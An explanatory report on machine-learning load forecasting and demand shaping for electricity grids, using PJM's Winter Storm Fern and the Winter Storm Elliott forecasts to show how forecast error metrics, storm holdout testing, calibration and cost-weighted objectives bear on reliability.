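# AI in electricity load forecasting and demand shaping: how to judge whether it can be trusted

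## What grid forecasting and demand-shaping systems decide

Electricity load forecasting predicts how much power customers will draw from the grid, anywhere from a few minutes to several days ahead. Demand shaping changes when or how much they draw, through prices, requests or direct switching of their equipment. Grid operators and utilities have done both for decades, mostly with statistical models, telephone calls and contracts with large factories. Machine learning now does a growing part of the forecasting, and demand shaping now extends to home batteries, car chargers, thermostats and data centres, many of which software can switch within seconds.

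A load forecast determines which power plants start and how much fuel they buy, and a demand-shaping price or signal determines whether a neighbourhood's cars charge at six in the evening or two in the morning. To trust such a system, a grid operator needs to know how well it scores and whether a good score goes with keeping the lights on at a tolerable cost.

### Why supply has to match demand

Power lines store almost no energy, so generators have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it. The load is the power that customers are drawing at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW.

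Frequency shows whether the two sides match. Generators across a grid spin in step and produce a current that alternates 60 times a second in North America and 50 times in Europe. If customers draw more power than the turbines deliver, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up. To a first approximation:

rate of change of frequency = f₀ × (supply − load) / (2 × H × S)

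Here f₀ is the normal frequency, S is the combined rating of the machines online, and H is their inertia constant, the number of seconds their stored energy could supply their full output. If a 60 Hz system with 60 GW of machines online and an H of 4 seconds loses a 2 GW plant, the frequency starts to fall at 0.25 Hz per second. With no response, it would pass 59.3 Hz in under three seconds. Automatic relays in North America begin to disconnect customers at about that level.

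Voltage is more local. It depends on reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains the electric and magnetic fields in lines and motors, and reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances. A region can therefore have enough megawatts in total and still have voltage problems at particular points.

Operators keep reserves to cover sudden shortfalls caused by breakdowns and forecast errors. These reserves are generation that stands ready or customers willing to cut their use. When reserves run out, the operator's remaining option is load shedding, which means having some customers cut off to keep power on for the rest. ERCOT, the operator for most of Texas, did this in February 2021. If load shedding comes too late, or the problem spreads too fast, failures can cascade. Generators and lines disconnect to avoid damage, which strains the equipment still connected until it disconnects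 too.

Spain and Portugal went through a cascade of this kind on 28 April 2025. The expert panel of ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and generators in Spain that cut their output quickly or disconnected. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), adds that neither an excess of renewable energy nor a lack of inertia caused the collapse. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW, all the load in both countries, in about 90 seconds. That is too short for a person to diagnose much, and software that moves gigawatts of load is subject to the same physics and acts at the same speed.

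### One winter morning, from forecast to action

PJM is the system operator for thirteen US states and Washington, D.C., which means it keeps electricity supply and demand in balance there. Its hourly load forecast covers the next seven days. According to PJM (2023), a weighted average of three commercial weather forecasts goes into a suite of neural networks and pattern-matching algorithms. The neural networks learn from past data how load relates to weather and the calendar, while the pattern-matching algorithms search for past days that resemble the coming one. PJM tuned some of these models for sudden weather changes, and others are blends. Dispatchers, the staff in the control room, then edit the forecast throughout their shift.

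On Thursday 22 January 2026, with Winter Storm Fern approaching, PJM forecast a load of 147,347 MW for 8 a.m. the following Tuesday. The winter record, set a year earlier, was about 144 GW. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) explains that growth in demand since the record added about 2 GW to the forecast, and that temperatures forecast to be two degrees Fahrenheit colder than on the record day added about 2 GW more.

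PJM had to act on the forecast early because of how gas is traded and delivered. Gas for a weekend trades as a block, and pipelines were requiring customers to take even hourly deliveries in the cold. PJM therefore had to tell gas-fired plants by 9 a.m. on Friday, 95 hours before the peak, whether to run at any point up to 10 a.m. on Tuesday. The cold was another reason to start plants early. Around 9,000 MW of plant in the region cannot start reliably between 10 and 20 °F, as Romero Luna (2026), in *Winter Storm Fern*, reported for PJM's independent market monitor. Having such a unit already running removes the risk that it fails to start.

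Next, on Saturday evening, PJM asked operators to keep oil-fired turbines with 32 hours of fuel or less for emergencies only. This took 90 units, totaling about 5 GW, out of normal service to save oil for the forecast peaks.

In the day-ahead market, utilities and retailers bid for the energy they expect their customers to need. PJM's own forecast plays no part at that stage, so machine learning can affect it only through the buyers' forecasts. According to its guide to balancing the grid, PJM accepts generators' offers from the cheapest upwards until they cover demand. Its engineers then check the schedule against PJM's load forecast and order more plants on if it falls short. This reliability run is typically complete by 18:30 on the day before, according to ps-wiki's *Real Time Energy Market*, which excerpts PJM's market manual. An error in PJM's forecast can therefore lead engineers to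 start another power station, even if it doesn't change the market's result.

Another excerpt from the manual, in ps-wiki's *Energy Market*, states the objective, the quantity a system is built or paid to improve. Dispatch and pricing are to serve load and meet the reserve requirements at the least cost. The program takes the load figure as given, so if that figure is wrong, it will minimise the cost of serving the wrong amount of load.

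The same calculation sets reserves and prices. Over the ten days from 24 January, PJM averaged almost 10,000 MW of reserves that could respond within 30 minutes. A plant that holds back a megawatt for reserve cannot sell it as energy, so a larger reserve requirement raises the prices of both energy and reserves, as Romero Luna notes. In real time, PJM joins the latest measured load to its hourly forecast with a smooth curve, which gives a forecast for every five minutes of the next six hours. The dispatch program uses this forecast, and PJM's computers send each generator a new output target every five minutes. PJM also calculates five-minute prices at more than 1,000 points on the grid, and any battery or factory that follows those prices reacts in turn.

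On Sunday 25 January, PJM called on demand response in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion (largely Virginia) zones from 12:30 to 19:00 to relieve a local transmission constraint. Demand response programmes pay customers to cut or shift their electricity use on request. For Tuesday, PJM issued a low-voltage alert and an alert that it might need demand response again.

Tuesday's effective temperature, which accounts for wind, was six degrees Fahrenheit higher than forecast the previous Thursday. Hourly load stayed below 140 GW throughout the storm, so the forecast for Tuesday was at least 7 GW too high. By PJM's estimate of about 1 GW per degree, the milder weather explains about 6 GW of that error. Closed schools and offices may explain much of the rest, because schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., long after PJM's 1 p.m. deadline for publishing the day-ahead forecast.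 PJM's hourly error averaged 1.73 per cent that month, according to Smith and Kimmel (2026) in *System Operations Report*. In Texas, demand during the storm was also lower than ERCOT had first forecast (ERCOT, 2026).

PJM avoided blackouts and had enough left over to sell emergency power to its neighbours. Romero Luna counts $805 million in uplift over the ten days, meaning payments to plants that ran on PJM's instructions and could not cover their costs from market prices. It is unclear how much of this came from the high forecast, since PJM also committed plants early because of gas supply and the risk of failed starts. Still, forecasting too low is riskier than forecasting too high. About 24 GW of generation was out of service during the event, and a forecast 7 GW too low would have left PJM with 7 GW less plant warmed up and fuelled.

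### The forms of demand shaping and who runs them

PJM's call on customers that Sunday was traditional demand response, with up to two hours' notice. Newer forms differ mainly in who operates the software and which electricity use it can shift.

| Form | Who runs it | What the software produces | What happens physically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying prices | Utility or retailer, usually under rules that a regulator approves | A price for each hour or shorter interval | Customers, or apps and timers acting for them, shift their use |
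| Direct switching | Utility or its contractor | A command to a device | Thermostats, water heaters and car chargers cut back or wait |
| Aggregation | Aggregator, a company that controls many small devices | An offer to the grid, then commands to each device | Thousands of devices respond together, like one power plant |
| Battery bidding | Battery owner or a trading firm | A price forecast and a set of bids | The battery charges, which adds load, or discharges |
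| Flexible data centres | Data-centre operator, on request from the utility | A new schedule for computing, cooling and backup power | The site draws less from the grid for a time |

Customers decide how to respond to prices, so nobody knows in advance how many households will put off the laundry. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to increase a reward, could set prices that shift customers' electricity use away from peak hours. ERCOT presents this as a possible application and does not list it among the tools it already uses.

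Aggregators get around the uncertainty by controlling devices directly. The result, which the industry calls a virtual power plant, can combine rooftop solar, electric vehicles, smart thermostats and some industrial equipment, with software that learns each household's preferences. *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a US Department of Energy projection that virtual power plants could meet 10 to 20 per cent of peak load by 2030. On a system with a 140 GW peak, that would be 14 to 28 GW, about as much as all the generation PJM had out of service during Fern. A mistaken command to a fleet that size would be comparable to losing several large power stations.

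Battery owners use software that forecasts prices and decides when to charge. ERCOT needs to know how much energy will be left in the batteries when it needs them, so it has a machine learning tool that forecasts their state of charge, as well as the behaviour of large flexible loads. ERCOT's tool is therefore partly predicting the output of the battery owners' software.

Data centres are the newest loads on the grid and individually the largest. Goldman Sachs estimates that US data centres will draw 66 GW in 2027, up from 31 GW in 2025, as the trade publication Utility Dive reported in June 2026. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, that a data centre's load follows the computing work, so it does not depend on the weather or the hour in the way that forecasting models assume.

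AI data centres can shift some of their electricity use because some computing jobs can wait. Researchers at Boston University estimated from modelling that these centres could vary their consumption by 18 to 55 per cent of its average and still meet their service requirements. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, sorts such flexibility into five classes. Class A covers help during rare, extreme stress on the grid, class B daily or weekly peaks, class C long energy shortages, class D sudden swings in supply or demand, and class E stabilising frequency.

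Emerald AI, whose software sits between utilities and data centres, is one example of how the parties can share control. The utility decides when to call for a reduction in power use. The two sides agree beforehand on the maximum size of the cut, the minimum notice, how often cuts may happen and how long they may last. The data centre also sets minimum power levels that must always be maintained. Within those limits, the software decides which jobs, cooling loads and backup supplies to adjust. The company's head of product told Utility Dive that utilities "retain full dispatch authority". That is accurate for the request itself, but the software and the data centre decide what slows down inside the building.

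### Who uses machine learning now

Grid operators have long used neural networks to forecast load. MISO, the operator for much of the central United States, has used them since 2013, and PJM counts its hourly forecast among its first applications of machine learning. The depth of the networks and the source of the weather data have changed recently.

Hydro-Québec put deep neural networks into production for load forecasting in October 2023, after five years of research, according to Verdict, a technology news site. During a heatwave on 22 May 2024, one of the utility's two older models predicted the usual drop in load, but the drop did not come, and an operator had to step in.

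*Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting* (DiGangi, 2026) reported in September that South Carolina's state-owned utility was adopting WeatherNext 2, a Google model that learns weather patterns from data and produces probabilistic forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Google is also helping Santee Cooper build a custom model that accounts for two man-made lakes that create their own microclimate. Tami Wilson, the utility's chief financial officer, said that a one-degree difference in the forecast can swing load by about 100 MW, and that a shortfall on a very cold or hot day could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency purchases. Wilson expects savings of millions of dollars a year, but she made that estimate at the launch of the partnership, and the utility has yet to publish results from a hard winter. Accountability and risk management are to stay with people,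 though Santee Cooper declined to say which processes it will hand to software agents.

Other uses are further from the physical controls. Besides its battery tool, ERCOT has a system that automatically detects anomalies in market prices. California's operator, CAISO, has added generative and agentic AI to its outage management system, where staff spend long hours reviewing outage information, according to DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last*, a promotional notice for an industry event.

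Surveys suggest that grid operators remain cautious about AI. CSIS cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70 per cent of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, and 23 per cent for daily operations such as load forecasting. The 23 per cent figure probably depends on what respondents count as AI, since control rooms have long used neural networks. Even so, operators told the agency that they preferred software in an advisory role. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) found in October that uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit were holding back wider use.

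How a utility gets its software also affects what it can know about how that software works. Stewart and colleagues distinguish utilities that build their own models, utilities that buy tools containing models, and utilities that install devices with built-in AI, such as smart meters. Small utilities mostly buy their tools and often lack the bargaining power to get suppliers to change them. A small utility may never have seen the objective its forecasting tool was trained on.

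### Whether "alignment" is the right word

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's mandatory reliability standards, addressed "AI alignment" as a subject for grid operators in November 2024. In AI research, where the term originated, it broadly means getting a system to pursue what people intend when they can give it only a stand-in, such as a score or a reward. On a grid, the intention is reliable power at a reasonable cost, and the stand-ins include average forecast error, dispatch cost, trading revenue and the measured reduction in a customer's load.

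Many power engineers would ask what the word "trust" adds. Grids have always run on imperfect forecasts and fallible machines, and engineers with methods for handling both would treat a bad neural network as one more component that can fail. Stewart and colleagues describe such an approach without needing the term. They rank applications by the consequence of failure and allow more automation where little is at stake, as with a customer's energy report. Where the stakes are high, as with automatic protection of equipment, they require a fallback, either a simpler rule or a human procedure. Redundancy and transparency address much of the remaining risk.

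Sceptics can add that badly chosen objectives also predate AI. PJM pays power plants for capacity, a commitment to be available when the grid needs them. Romero Luna notes that a plant can qualify under the present rules even if it cannot start below 10 °F, takes 48 hours to start, or has fuel for only 24 hours. An owner can therefore meet the rules and still be unable to supply power on a freezing morning. This problem does not involve machine learning, and the market monitor's remedy is to tighten the definition of capacity.

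The capacity example also shows a limit of the component view. Inspection, redundancy and outage statistics all address equipment that departs from its specification, so they miss the problem when a plant meets a poor one. A second plant built to the same rule is no backup, because it will fail to start on the same morning. Software makes this worse in one respect, since a good optimiser will find the cheapest way to satisfy a rule faster and more thoroughly than a plant owner would.

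Harm can come from a fault in the system or from the system pursuing its stated objective well. One way to tell which is to imagine the same system with every defect repaired and better performance on its own measure. If the harm shrinks, it came from a fault, and the engineer's usual remedies apply. If the harm stays the same or grows, the objective needs changing, and a backup built to the same objective will not help. Hydro-Québec's missed heatwave was a fault, because a better forecaster would have seen that load was not going to drop. PJM's high forecast for 27 January was also a fault, and most of the error came from the weather data. The plant that qualifies for capacity payments but cannot start in the cold is a problem with the objective. Looking for such problems matters more than whether they are called misalignment.

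Some cases are harder to classify. EPRI's *Load Forecasting Initiative* notes that modern forecasts are accurate on average but can perform poorly in extreme events such as Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, and it proposes adding more varied examples to the training data. That treats the weakness as a fault, and it may well be one, since extreme days are scarce in any record. But if a utility chooses its forecaster by average error over a year, a few hours of very large errors barely change the figure, and a model can keep improving by that measure without getting any better at forecasting load in a deep freeze.

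## Testing a load forecast on the days that matter

Most system operators judge a load forecast by its mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For each hour or day they take the gap between the forecast and the actual load, ignore whether the forecast was high or low, and divide by the actual load. MAPE is the average of those percentages:

MAPE = (100 / n) × Σ |forecast − actual| / actual

Suppose an erratic model is off by 1.5 per cent on thirty days of a month and by 10 per cent on the thirty-first. Its MAPE is 55 ÷ 31, or about 1.8 per cent. A steady model that is off by 2 per cent every day scores worse, at 2.0 per cent. But if load is 140 GW on the erratic model's bad day, that model misses by 14 GW and the steady one by 2.8 GW. The 14 GW miss is larger than the roughly 10 GW of 30-minute reserves that PJM carried during Winter Storm Fern.

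Root mean square error, which squares the errors before averaging them and then takes the square root, gives large misses more weight. It is 2.3 per cent for the erratic model and 2.0 per cent for the steady one, so the ranking reverses. But a single bad day counts for less in a longer record. If the erratic model has only one such day in a year, its root mean square error is 1.6 per cent and it ranks first again. Neither measure shows whether a forecast was too high or too low, or whether the miss fell at the morning peak or at 3 a.m.

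Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for the Texas utility commission and for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, told S&P Global (2023) that average error was "wholly inappropriate" here, because "what matters is not the mean but the misses". Silverstein is right about reliability, and the industry has no standard for how large a miss is acceptable. But "wholly" goes a little far, because average error is a fair guide to what a forecast costs on the 350 or so ordinary days of a year. It is also calculated from thousands of hours, whereas a year's worst miss is a single observation.

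### Winter Storm Fern: a good month with two large misses

Smith and Kimmel put PJM's average forecast error for January 2026 at 1.73 per cent over all hours and 1.87 per cent at the daily peaks. PJM aims for 3 per cent or less, and its peak forecasts missed that target on four days.

| January 2026 | Average hourly error | Error at the daily peak | PJM's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | 1.74% too low | 3.56% too low | Colder than forecast |
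| 20th | 2.01% too high | 4.07% too high | Demand stayed low after the holiday, despite colder weather |
| 27th | 4.59% too high | 7.65% too high | Much warmer than forecast |
| 28th | 4.24% too high | 5.41% too high | Much warmer than forecast |

Leaving out the 27th and 28th, two of the worst forecasting days of the winter, would have lowered the month's hourly average by about 0.2 points, to about 1.5 per cent.

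PJM's forecast for Tuesday 27 January barely changed as the day approached. It was 147.3 GW on the Thursday before and 147.2 GW on Monday evening, but the load peaked at about 136.4 GW, more than 10 GW lower. Milder weather accounts for about 6 GW of the error. School and office closures may explain much of the rest, and PJM is still working out how to include them in its forecasts. ERCOT gave the same two reasons for low demand in Texas. PJM's forecast for Wednesday got worse as the day approached, rising from 140.2 GW six days ahead to 144.4 GW the evening before, while the actual peak was 136.6 GW.

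Those two days were also the most expensive of the storm. In PJM's preliminary accounts, uplift was $203 million on Tuesday and $166 million on Wednesday, together nearly half of the $805 million total. The whole total cannot be attributed to the forecast, however. Gas-fired plants received about 99 per cent of the uplift, and some had told PJM that their weekend gas supply terms required them to run for 72 hours at a time. PJM would have paid for much of that running even with a perfect forecast for Tuesday. Romero Luna also found that 51 units in northern Illinois received 31 per cent of the money, which suggests causes specific to those plants. Separating the cost of forecast error from these other costs would require rerunning PJM's scheduling with the actual load.

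### Winter Storm Elliott: too low almost everywhere

When Winter Storm Elliott crossed the eastern United States in December 2022, load forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. On 22 December, PJM's staff raised the next day's forecast peak from 124,600 to 127,000 MW, but the load reached 136,010 MW, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). S&P Global gives comparable figures for two other operators.

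| Operator | Day | Day-ahead forecast of the peak | Actual peak | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 22 December | 67,775 MW | 73,658 MW | 8.0% |
| PJM | 23 December | 127,000 MW | 136,010 MW | 6.6% |
| MISO | 23 December | 100,033 MW | 105,916 MW | 5.6% |

FERC and NERC's official investigation, *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), examined the eight operators at the centre of the storm, including PJM, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and Duke Energy's two systems in the Carolinas. The eight made 64 forecasts between them for the peaks of 23 and 24 December, one to four days ahead. Only eight of the 64 were too high. The average error was 11.25 per cent for the 23rd and 8.51 per cent for the 24th. PJM's record gave no reason to expect errors this large, since its peak error exceeded 3 per cent on only one day between 1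 and 23 December.

The models had very few similar days to learn from. Most of the eight operators, including PJM, trained theirs on three years of history. For December 2022, that excluded every earlier cold spell PJM now uses for comparison (January 2014, February 2015 and January 2019). MISO found no December day in its records with temperatures close to those it expected on the 23rd. The temperature in parts of PJM fell 29 °F in twelve hours; the previous record was 22 °F. The cold also arrived on a holiday weekend, when models forecast lower load because workplaces are closed.

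Different kinds of model fail in different ways in such conditions. A method that searches for similar past days, as some of PJM's do, can only return loads from days in its archive. A model built from decision trees gives roughly the same answer for every temperature below the coldest in its training data. Regression lines and neural networks extrapolate, but actual load starts to rise more steeply just where the data run out. In deep cold, heat pumps fall back on electric resistance heating, and a home with a heat pump can draw up to four times as much power at −10 °F as at 32 °F, according to FERC and NERC.

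Better weather forecasts would have helped only in part. Operators that reran their models with the actual temperatures still got the load wrong. Human judgement both helped and hurt. PJM's staff were right to raise the forecast for the 23rd, though they didn't raise it enough. Then, while the cold front was still moving in, load was below forecast, and the staff concluded that the holiday was holding demand down and would do so again on the 24th. According to Sotkiewicz, a forecast made early on the 23rd for 8 a.m. the next day was 8.62 per cent too low.

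### How much of the load shedding came from the forecasts

Six systems in the Southeast shed more than 5,400 MW of load in total, at different times. FERC and NERC's *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023) reports that TVA shed as much as 3,000 MW at once during nearly eight hours of cuts, and that Duke's cuts peaked at over 1,900 MW and lasted about three hours. PJM did not shed any load.

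Failed power plants were the larger cause. At the worst point, 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly out of service. Mechanical and electrical faults accounted for 41 per cent of the capacity lost during the storm, freezing for 31 per cent and fuel problems for 24 per cent. PJM began 23 December with about 158 GW of operating capacity. If those plants had kept running, PJM would have had about 22 GW to spare even at the actual load. TVA's unplanned outages grew by 6,000 MW in the seven hours to 8 a.m. that day, which was twice the largest amount of load it had to cut.

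The 5.4 GW cannot be divided cleanly between bad forecasts and failed plants, because each made the other worse. Many gas-fired plants had no fuel arranged when their operators called on them, and by then there was no gas to buy. A low forecast makes such late calls more likely, so it probably caused some of the failures recorded as fuel problems. Importing power was not a solution either, because most neighbouring grids were short at the same hours.

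PJM's costly caution during Fern was partly a response to Elliott. Romero Luna credits PJM's conservative scheduling since Elliott with cutting fuel-related outages from about 9,500 MW at the peak of that storm to about 1,600 MW at the peak of Fern. A forecaster can't treat forecasting too high and too low as equally bad, and the next section discusses how to price each error.

### Whether machine learning does better in extreme weather

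Hydro-Québec's experience is the best operational evidence for neural network forecasts. In the heatwave of 22 May 2024, the older of its two legacy models needed corrections of 1,500 MW, while the neural networks correctly forecast that load would not fall as usual. Sylvain Clermont, who led a United Nations case study of the utility, told Verdict that both kinds of model are accurate on a typical day, but that the traditional one goes wrong on a growing number of days. If so, average error understates the neural networks' value. However, the figures come from the utility itself and cover one day in May, not a January peak.

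Research comparisons give more mixed results. *ElecLoad* (2026) compares ARIMAX, a classical statistical method, with LightGBM, a machine learning method that uses decision trees. Measured by total absolute error as a share of total load, LightGBM's day-ahead forecasts were clearly better on data from PJM (4.89 per cent against 7.01) and the Southwest Power Pool (4.76 against 6.25). On data from ERCOT, in Texas, ARIMAX was slightly ahead (7.44 per cent against 7.55). LightGBM was ahead there by root mean square error (8.51 against 8.86), so a Texas utility could justify either method by its choice of measure.

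All of these errors are also far larger than PJM's 1.73 per cent in January 2026, though the comparison is rough because the data and inputs differ. Beating the usual research baselines does not show that a new model would beat the forecast a control room already uses.

Extreme weather remains hard for newer methods. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) reports that in California both the typical error and the chance of a large miss rise at temperature extremes, though weather data narrows the errors where temperature drives the load. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) introduces a model meant to learn from very few extreme days and reports that it did better than related methods on unseen extreme days in PJM and New England, but the model's developers ran that comparison. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) presents a weather model adapted for Hydro-Québec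 and reports gains over the standard European forecast that hold through evening peaks and the harshest winter months. Those figures also come from the model's developers, and they measure weather error, not load error.

Some tests can't show whether a forecast can be trusted on the days that matter. Foundation models for time series are large models that developers train on many kinds of data and then apply to a new series, with or without further training. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) tests them on ERCOT's load zones, using 2017 data for further training and 2018 data to test the models without further training. Each forecast used only the past values of the series, and a model with no weather input can't anticipate a cold front, even if it is accurate on average.

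### Holding out whole storms

A utility has to test candidate models on its own storms. Conditions in use may differ from those in the training data, a problem called distribution shift. To measure its effect, the utility removes an entire storm and several days on either side from the training data, trains the model on the rest, and has it forecast the removed days. It repeats this for every storm on record.

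Removing whole events from the training data matters because neighbouring hours are so alike. If the tester assigns hours to training and test sets at random, a model can train on 7 a.m. of a blizzard and be tested on 8 a.m. A subtler mistake is to leave the worst event in the training data. Suppose a Texas utility tests a model on a recent cold spell but trains it on data that include Winter Storm Uri, the February 2021 freeze in which ERCOT shed 20,000 MW of load. A good score would show how the model handles a cold spell after training on a worse one, but not how it would have handled Uri when it arrived. With a foundation model, the developer may have already trained on the storm that the utility is holding out, because grid load data are public.

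The choice of weather input also changes the result. Many studies give the model the weather that actually occurred, which no control room has in advance. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) instead compares eight models using uncertain weather inputs. The most informative test runs the model twice for each storm, once with the weather forecast as issued and once with the observed weather. For the Tuesday of Fern, using the observed weather should remove about 6 GW of the error and leave more than 4 GW to explain. Operators that ran this test for Elliott found that much of the error remained even with the observed weather.

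A handful of storms supports only weak conclusions. If a model's error stays within 5 per cent in all five held-out storms, the chance of a larger error in the next storm could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If a new model were only as good as the old one, it would still beat it in at least four storms out of five about 19 per cent of the time. Both calculations assume that storms are independent and alike, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Developers also know how past storms turned out, and if they keep adjusting a model until it passes, the held-out storms have in effect become training data.

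### Scoring by weather and by worst miss

Next, the utility should score the forecast separately for ordinary days, heatwaves, cold snaps, rapid temperature drops, and holidays that coincide with any of these. It has to define these categories before seeing the results. One workable definition of a cold snap, from *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026), is at least three consecutive days with minimum temperatures below the 5th percentile for that calendar month.

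Under that paper's rules, extreme weather makes up between 6.2 and 9.8 per cent of the test hours on five grids. In a one-year test, that would be 23 to 36 days. Each spell lasts at least three days, so those days would include at most twelve separate events. A test with hundreds of hours of extreme weather may therefore cover only a few storms, which is weaker evidence than the number of hours suggests. Averaging over all cold snaps can also hide large errors during the most severe ones, just as an annual average can hide errors during cold snaps in general. Winter Storm Uri, for example, was about 8 °C colder than the paper's threshold for a cold snap, but would be averaged with much milder spells.

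*Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* compares each day's load curve with those of the seven days before and after. This detects abrupt changes well, but days during Fern would be harder to detect, because a day in the middle of a long cold spell resembles the days around it.

The largest error should be reported beside these averages, in megawatts as well as per cent, so that operators can compare it with the reserves they hold. Inflating every forecast is an easy way to reduce that error, so *Reliable Grid Forecasting* also reports the average bias and the share of hours in which the forecast was too high. Limiting those two figures removed some of the model's apparent gains on extreme errors. Elliott shows why it can be hard to decide in practice whether to raise a forecast. Two utilities, LG&E/KU in Kentucky and Santee Cooper, had added a margin to cover forecast error and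 had the lowest errors of the eight operators on 24 December, but the same margin would make the forecast too high on a mild day.

A forecast's largest error on record is a single observation. It can stay the same or grow as the record gets longer, and it doesn't limit how large later errors can be.

### Checking the uncertainty ranges

Many newer forecasts give a range as well as a single number. A forecast is calibrated if its 90 per cent ranges, for example, contain the actual load 90 per cent of the time. Over a year of hourly forecasts, the load may fall outside those ranges for 876 hours. These could include all 96 hours of a four-day storm, and the forecast would still be calibrated. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) cites research showing that a forecast can be calibrated overall but unreliable for extreme events.

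One remedy is adaptive conformal inference, which widens the forecast range after a miss and narrows it after a success. *Local Matters* (2026) finds that this method keeps the intended share of outcomes within the range over the long run, but can still produce repeated misses over short operating periods, particularly when conditions change suddenly. The paper's version makes a larger correction when recent coverage has been poor, and it improved short-run calibration on nine energy datasets. Neither version widens the range until after a miss. For a day-ahead forecast, this delays the correction by a day, which is a long time in an event like Winter Storm Elliott, where most of the damage occurred over two days.

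The scarcity of extreme days also limits the confidence level that any forecast range can support. The standard conformal method sets the range's width from past errors, and a range with a failure rate of α needs at least 1/α − 1 of them. For daily peaks, a 99 per cent range needs 99 past days and a 99.99 per cent range needs 9,999, or about 27 years. With fewer, the method returns an infinite range, as *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) demonstrates with river-flow data. That paper's alternative gives a finite range by extrapolating from the largest errors on record. The extra confidence depends on an assumption about how extreme errors are distributed, which a few storms can't confirm.

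For the rarest conditions, a list of plausible bad cases may serve operators better than a precise percentage. FERC and NERC make a similar recommendation that, several days before extreme cold, operators consider a wider range of outcomes for load, plant failures, fuel and neighbouring grids' needs together.

### Running the new forecast beside the old one

A new forecast should run alongside the existing one, with staff recording both, before it affects the grid. Hydro-Québec now uses its neural networks as the main model, but it still runs the older models and has people look into large disagreements between the two. According to LF Energy, Hydro-Québec also develops its forecasting library as open source, so outsiders can test the code.

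ERCOT's experience in 2022 shows the risk of changing software just before bad weather. An upgrade to its main forecasting system, from the vendor Itron, went live on 6 December and double-counted the effect of holidays. ERCOT noticed in the days before Elliott and fell back on other forecasts, including a General Electric system whose models relied on a single weather provider. An ERCOT forecaster said that the backup's errors were larger than Itron's would have been. Itron denied that its software was at fault and said that ERCOT had not had time to test the changes thoroughly. Both accounts support running an upgrade in parallel through at least one holiday period. They also support testing the fallback as carefully as the main system. (By Itron's own figure, its software forecasts about 65 per cent of the peak load of North America's nine grid operators, which raises the question of correlated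 failure that a later section takes up.)

The record should include the forecast before and after staff edit it. For Elliott, that would show that one edit helped, while another judgement hurt. Electricity buyers' bids offer another comparison at no cost. For the morning peak on 27 January 2026, buyers bid for 137,183 MW, within 1 GW of the actual load and 10 GW below PJM's forecast. Two days later, their bids were about 3 GW too low. Buyers bid below PJM's forecast throughout the storm, so their accuracy on 27 January may reflect habit more than skill.

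A year of parallel running may not include a serious test. PJM's list of notable cold spells covers six of the thirteen winters from 2013–14 to 2025–26, so a one-winter trial would have had a slightly better than even chance of including none of them. Agreement between two models is also weak evidence when both use the same weather data. During Winter Storm Fern, every load model that relied on the overly cold weather forecasts would have predicted too much load.

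### Watching for changes in the load itself

A model can pass all these tests and later go out of date. Rooftop solar lowers the load that the operator sees on sunny days, data centres add load that hardly depends on temperature, and remote work has made building closures more common. PJM tracks such changes and retrains its models. A simple way to detect them is to plot the forecast's signed error over time for each zone, hour and temperature band. If a zone's forecast is 200 MW too low at every hour for a month, a new data centre is a more likely cause than the weather.

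This makes it hard to choose how much history to use. PJM's three-year window in 2022 kept the training data close to current habits but excluded the most useful cold days. A longer window would have included 2014, but there were fewer data centres and less rooftop solar then. A utility can keep old storms in the training data and adjust them for load growth, though the adjustment is itself a forecast of how current customers would behave in that weather.

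Monitoring works less well for changes that barely show up on ordinary days. If thousands of households replace gas furnaces with heat pumps during a run of mild winters, the forecast error may drift only slightly. The full effect on load will appear on the first morning cold enough to switch on the heat pumps' backup resistance heaters, and the utility's records of past storms won't show it.

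## Setting an objective that counts blackouts

A load forecast that is too low can do far more harm than one that is too high. To reflect this difference in its objective, an operator has to put a price on each kind of error. The two prices then determine how much supply to plan for.

### From two prices to a target

Let c_u be the cost of each megawatt-hour (MWh) of load that supply fails to meet, and c_o the cost of each MWh of supply that goes unused. Suppose an operator plans to supply q MWh in a given hour and considers adding one more. If load turns out higher than q, the extra MWh saves c_u. Otherwise it wastes c_o. With F(q) as the probability that load is no higher than q, the extra MWh is worth having as long as:

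c_u × (1 − F(q)) > c_o × F(q)

Expected cost is lowest where the two sides are equal, which gives:

F(q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

The operator should therefore plan for that quantile of load, the level that load stays below with that probability. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to order copies before knowing how many will sell. If the two costs are equal, that quantile is the median.

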